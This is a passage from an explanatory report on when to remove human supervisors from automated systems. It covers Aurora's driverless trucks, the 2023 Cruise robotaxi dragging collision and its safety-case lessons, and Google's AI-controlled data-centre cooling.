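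The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports and can seek a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, but it doesn't license a company to move from one stage to the next. NHTSA can have a fault corrected nationwide, though usually after it has appeared on the road, whereas California can refuse a weak safety case before a company removes its safety drivers, but only within the state.

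A third agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, also regulates companies that run robotaxis, and the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. A robotaxi company in California may therefore have to meet different requirements from two state agencies, and it can also face a recall from a federal agency.

### Aurora and the observer in the cab

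Many parties can have a say in removing a supervisor, as they did at Aurora, a Pittsburgh-based developer of self-driving trucks. The company "closes" a safety case when it judges that the evidence supports every claim in the case. It closed the case for its first driverless trucks in 2025 and launched them commercially in Texas that spring.

At first an observer sat in the back of the cab. Weeks later PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer, wanted the observer in the driver's seat while the trucks still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora agreed, although it had already concluded that the trucks were acceptably safe without anyone behind the wheel.

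Aurora said PACCAR's request to move the observer forward did not reflect any safety or technical problem, and that the observer did not interact with the truck in driverless mode. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said observers "could be in any seat". If so, the move made little difference to the driving. But it put a person at the controls of a vehicle with PACCAR's name on it, and showed that a manufacturer can reject a conclusion that the developer has accepted.

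In July 2026, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, based on a model from another manufacturer, International, with nobody in the front seats. A roadside assistance worker sometimes rides in the rear, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises. Aurora promotes its trucks one set of conditions at a time. It closed its safety case again for the new truck and hardware, and Lockridge reports that it has used the same framework to approve night driving and new routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo.

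Neither PACCAR nor Volvo, two manufacturers that work with Aurora, has yet fully approved operation without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley research note cited in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Morgan Stanley expects PACCAR to agree eventually and Volvo to follow when it begins its own driverless operations in early 2027. Aurora's software can therefore run without an observer in one make of truck but not in another. In California, where Aurora would have to start from the first stage, even the new trucks would need a safety driver.

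| Party | What it decided | Power over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The trucks are acceptably safe without a driver | Can remove or restore the supervisor in its own fleet |
| PACCAR | An observer should sit behind the wheel of its trucks | Can withhold its approval |
| Edge Case, a safety consultancy | The safety case is "well-structured" | None; it gives an opinion |
| California DMV | Aurora may test with a safety driver | Can refuse, restrict or suspend a permit |

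Investors have no formal vote on removing the observer, but they exert pressure. Morgan Stanley's analyst called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" in proving the technology ready for commercial use. Aurora's incentive to remove the observer was therefore partly financial, which is a good reason for somebody without a stake in the launch to examine the safety case first. Edge Case's review helps, but Aurora has not had to publish the whole case, so other road users must rely on the judgement of people who have read it.

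Aurora said that observers also helped if a truck broke down. A truck stranded on a motorway at night may need warning triangles, and police officers may want to speak to somebody. The safety case for an empty cab has to assign each of these tasks to the vehicle, a remote operator or a roadside team, and show that help will arrive in time.

### Severe events are too rare to count in advance

By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles. If none of those miles included a serious crash, the company could exclude, at 95% confidence, a serious-crash rate above about one in 147,000 miles. The same record over California's 500,000 miles would lower that limit to one in 167,000. Either distance is enough to detect frequent faults, but fatal crashes are hundreds of times rarer than either limit.

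American roads have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles driven. A company needs about 300 million miles without a death to exclude a rate of one per 100 million with the same clean-run formula. At the pace of Aurora's first 14 months, that would take nearly 800 years. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would still need ten years. A company therefore can't use death counts to justify running its first truck with nobody in the cab, although they can reveal a problem once the fleet is large.

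The average for all roads is also too lenient a target for trucks that stay on motorways, because they avoid many hazards of ordinary driving. But if a driverless truck is much safer than a human driver, waiting for statistical proof leads to avoidable deaths. The company still can't measure the rate any faster, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, hard braking and simulations of rare events, and on an argument that the vehicle responds safely to whole classes of situation.

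Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had driven far more miles than Aurora. Its cars drove over five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian. That record ruled out a pedestrian injury rate above about one per 1.7 million miles, but it contained almost no evidence about what a car would do after hitting somebody.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise (2024) published the findings of an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car, which had no passengers or safety driver, hit her at about 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact.

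About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again. Its software had selected an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic after a less severe collision. The car dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

The software chose the manoeuvre because of two errors. First, it classified a frontal impact as a side impact; a frontal classification would have triggered an emergency stop. Its collision detector inferred where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software located her beside the car. Second, the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane and searched for another place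 to stop. If either the classification or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

After a collision, the software treated every object as a person unless it was a vehicle or similarly large object, so it did not need to recognise the object as a pedestrian. This cautious default did not help because the choice of response also depended on the point of impact. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Every component worked roughly as its designers intended, as Google's quota software did in 2021.

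The next table compares the manoeuvre with the five parts of a safety case. The stricter entries in the last column are illustrative, but the first two follow recommendations in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's analysis of the investigators' reports.

| Part | What the car had | A stricter entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | A collision diagnosed as less severe, and a position diagnosed as outside the outermost lane | The position of every nearby person is known, including under the car; otherwise stay still |
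| False positives | No published rate | Wait for a remote operator after any collision with a possible person |
| Worst-case impact | Up to 100 feet of further movement | No movement while someone could be underneath |
| Reversal procedure | None that could undo an injury | Call the emergency services at once; keep the car still until they arrive |
| Self-monitoring | A check on differences between wheel speeds | Stop at the first unexpected resistance, and check the side cameras |

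The trigger was wrong because "side impact" was only a diagnosis, and the software acted on it without a hard stop in case the most dangerous alternative was true. The car had recently been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, had lost her, and had then hit something. Koopman argues that after this the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. The software didn't wait for their response, so they could only watch. California's later requirement to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds would not have helped, because the whole sequence lasted 8.8 seconds. For a supervisor to intervene in time, they have to be in the car and attentive, or the car has to stay still until they answer.

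A car that waits blocks traffic, and another vehicle may run into it. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped in the street, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. Under the break-even rule, if dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move off only when the software is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is underneath. Nobody can defend the exact ratio, but any plausible one requires far more confidence than a brief glimpse of a leg could provide.

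The owners of this action had limited how far the car would move, but that was a weak bound on the harm it could do while moving. According to the investigators, the car could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet. That limit might be reasonable on an empty road, but even a few feet can cause terrible injuries to somebody trapped under the car.

A check meant for mechanical faults ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned differently from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the first contact the software concluded that the car's ability to drive had deteriorated. The car stopped three seconds later. The check probably spared her from being dragged further, but it detected only the resistance, not its cause. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part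 of a person.

Koopman objects to the industry calling the intended result of such manoeuvres a "minimal risk condition". The term refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The name can discourage designers from treating the manoeuvre as hazardous. Owners of any fallback, whether a rollback, a failover or a pull-over, should write a full entry for it, because software usually starts a fallback when something has already gone wrong and its information about the world is least reliable.

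### Reporting the failure and demoting the fleet

The day after the crash, engineers at Cruise asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Rarity was the wrong test, because the crash had contradicted the safety argument's premise that pulling over after a collision makes people safer, and every other car with the same software could make the same mistake.

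The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement, which dragged the pedestrian, at their first meeting. The Quinn Emanuel report found that Cruise had tried to play the full video but had internet problems, and that its staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. A regulator that relies on a company's safety case also relies on the company to report evidence against that case, so an omission like this weakens the safety case's other claims.

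The recall followed in November. NHTSA (2023) lists 950 affected systems and says the collision detector may wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated the supervised test cars and had to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. It fixed the problem quickly once it knew what to change, which suggests that the cars lacked a hard stop more because of poor analysis than because of technical limits.

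The published account is also limited, because Exponent redacted much of the technical material and both documents exclude Cruise's wider safety practices. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover the parent company's internal discussions. Koopman and Exponent emphasise different findings about the first impact. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman stresses Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided contact by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The dragging is less contentious, because Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

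Koopman concludes that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early, and that earlier incidents, including obstruction of emergency crews, had given ample warning. In a shorter follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he says that either waiting for remote confirmation before moving or keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Waiting for confirmation is much cheaper and would have left the rest of the service unsupervised.

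### Google's data-centre cooling

Between 2016 and 2018, Google removed human approval from data-centre cooling, a slower physical system than a road vehicle. Chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove heat from the servers, and their settings interact, which makes them hard to optimise by hand. In July 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on the plant's sensor data had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The networks recommended settings, which operators applied. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

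During this propose stage, operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018, the two companies announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of cooling-system sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient combination that satisfied the safety constraints.

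| Part | Safeguard announced in 2018 | What an owner would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | A decision every five minutes, using current sensor data | What happens when a sensor is wrong but plausible |
| False positives | The software discards actions whose effect it predicts with low confidence | How often the remaining predictions are wrong |
| Worst-case impact | The cloud software and the local control system each check actions against safety constraints | Whether both checks rely on the same sensors or the same list |
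| Reversal procedure | A smooth transfer to the older, rule-based controls | How hot the servers could become during the transfer |
| Self-monitoring | Continuous checks for broken constraints and lost communication | How often these checks ended AI control |

Operators could leave AI control at any time. The developers also restricted the software to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. Average savings rose from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months as the software gathered more data. The 30% and the 40% from 2016 come from different measurements, so they don't show that direct control saved less than recommendations. The announcement gave no count of overrides, rejected actions or automatic transfers, so it supports the claim about savings better than the claim about safety.

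The evidence published since then is modest. In 2022, DeepMind and Google described live experiments, run with the building equipment company Trane, in which similar software cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two other facilities. The paper discusses difficulties that matter for a safety case, including learning from records of a plant that operators always kept within safe limits. Such records contain almost no examples of the dangerous states the software must avoid.

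### A safe state to return to

Cooling can't stop, because the servers keep producing heat. Google's software could hand over safely because the rule-based controls had run the same plant before and remained available. The owners can rehearse this transfer during normal operation, time it, and measure the highest temperature reached. They also have to repeat the rehearsal after changing the plant, since the old rules may not suit new chillers, and operators who seldom use those rules may forget how they behave.

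The fallback is also easier in a cooling plant because operators have more time. A plant usually takes minutes to get dangerously hot, and the software acted every five minutes, so an operator might notice a bad setting and reverse it before anything failed. A truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 950 feet in the ten seconds a remote operator might need to understand the video, and once the cab is empty, there is no driver on board to take over.

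The truck therefore needs its own fallback. Roush, which installs Aurora's equipment, fits redundant systems to the new trucks so that a single failure need not leave a vehicle without steering or brakes. But the redundant system still has to choose between stopping in the lane, which risks a collision from behind, and steering to a hard shoulder where somebody may be changing a tyre. Server restart software can respond to uncertainty by stopping and calling an engineer, but a truck's developers have to work out which stop is safest in each part of the operating area and keep the truck off roads where no stop is safe enough.
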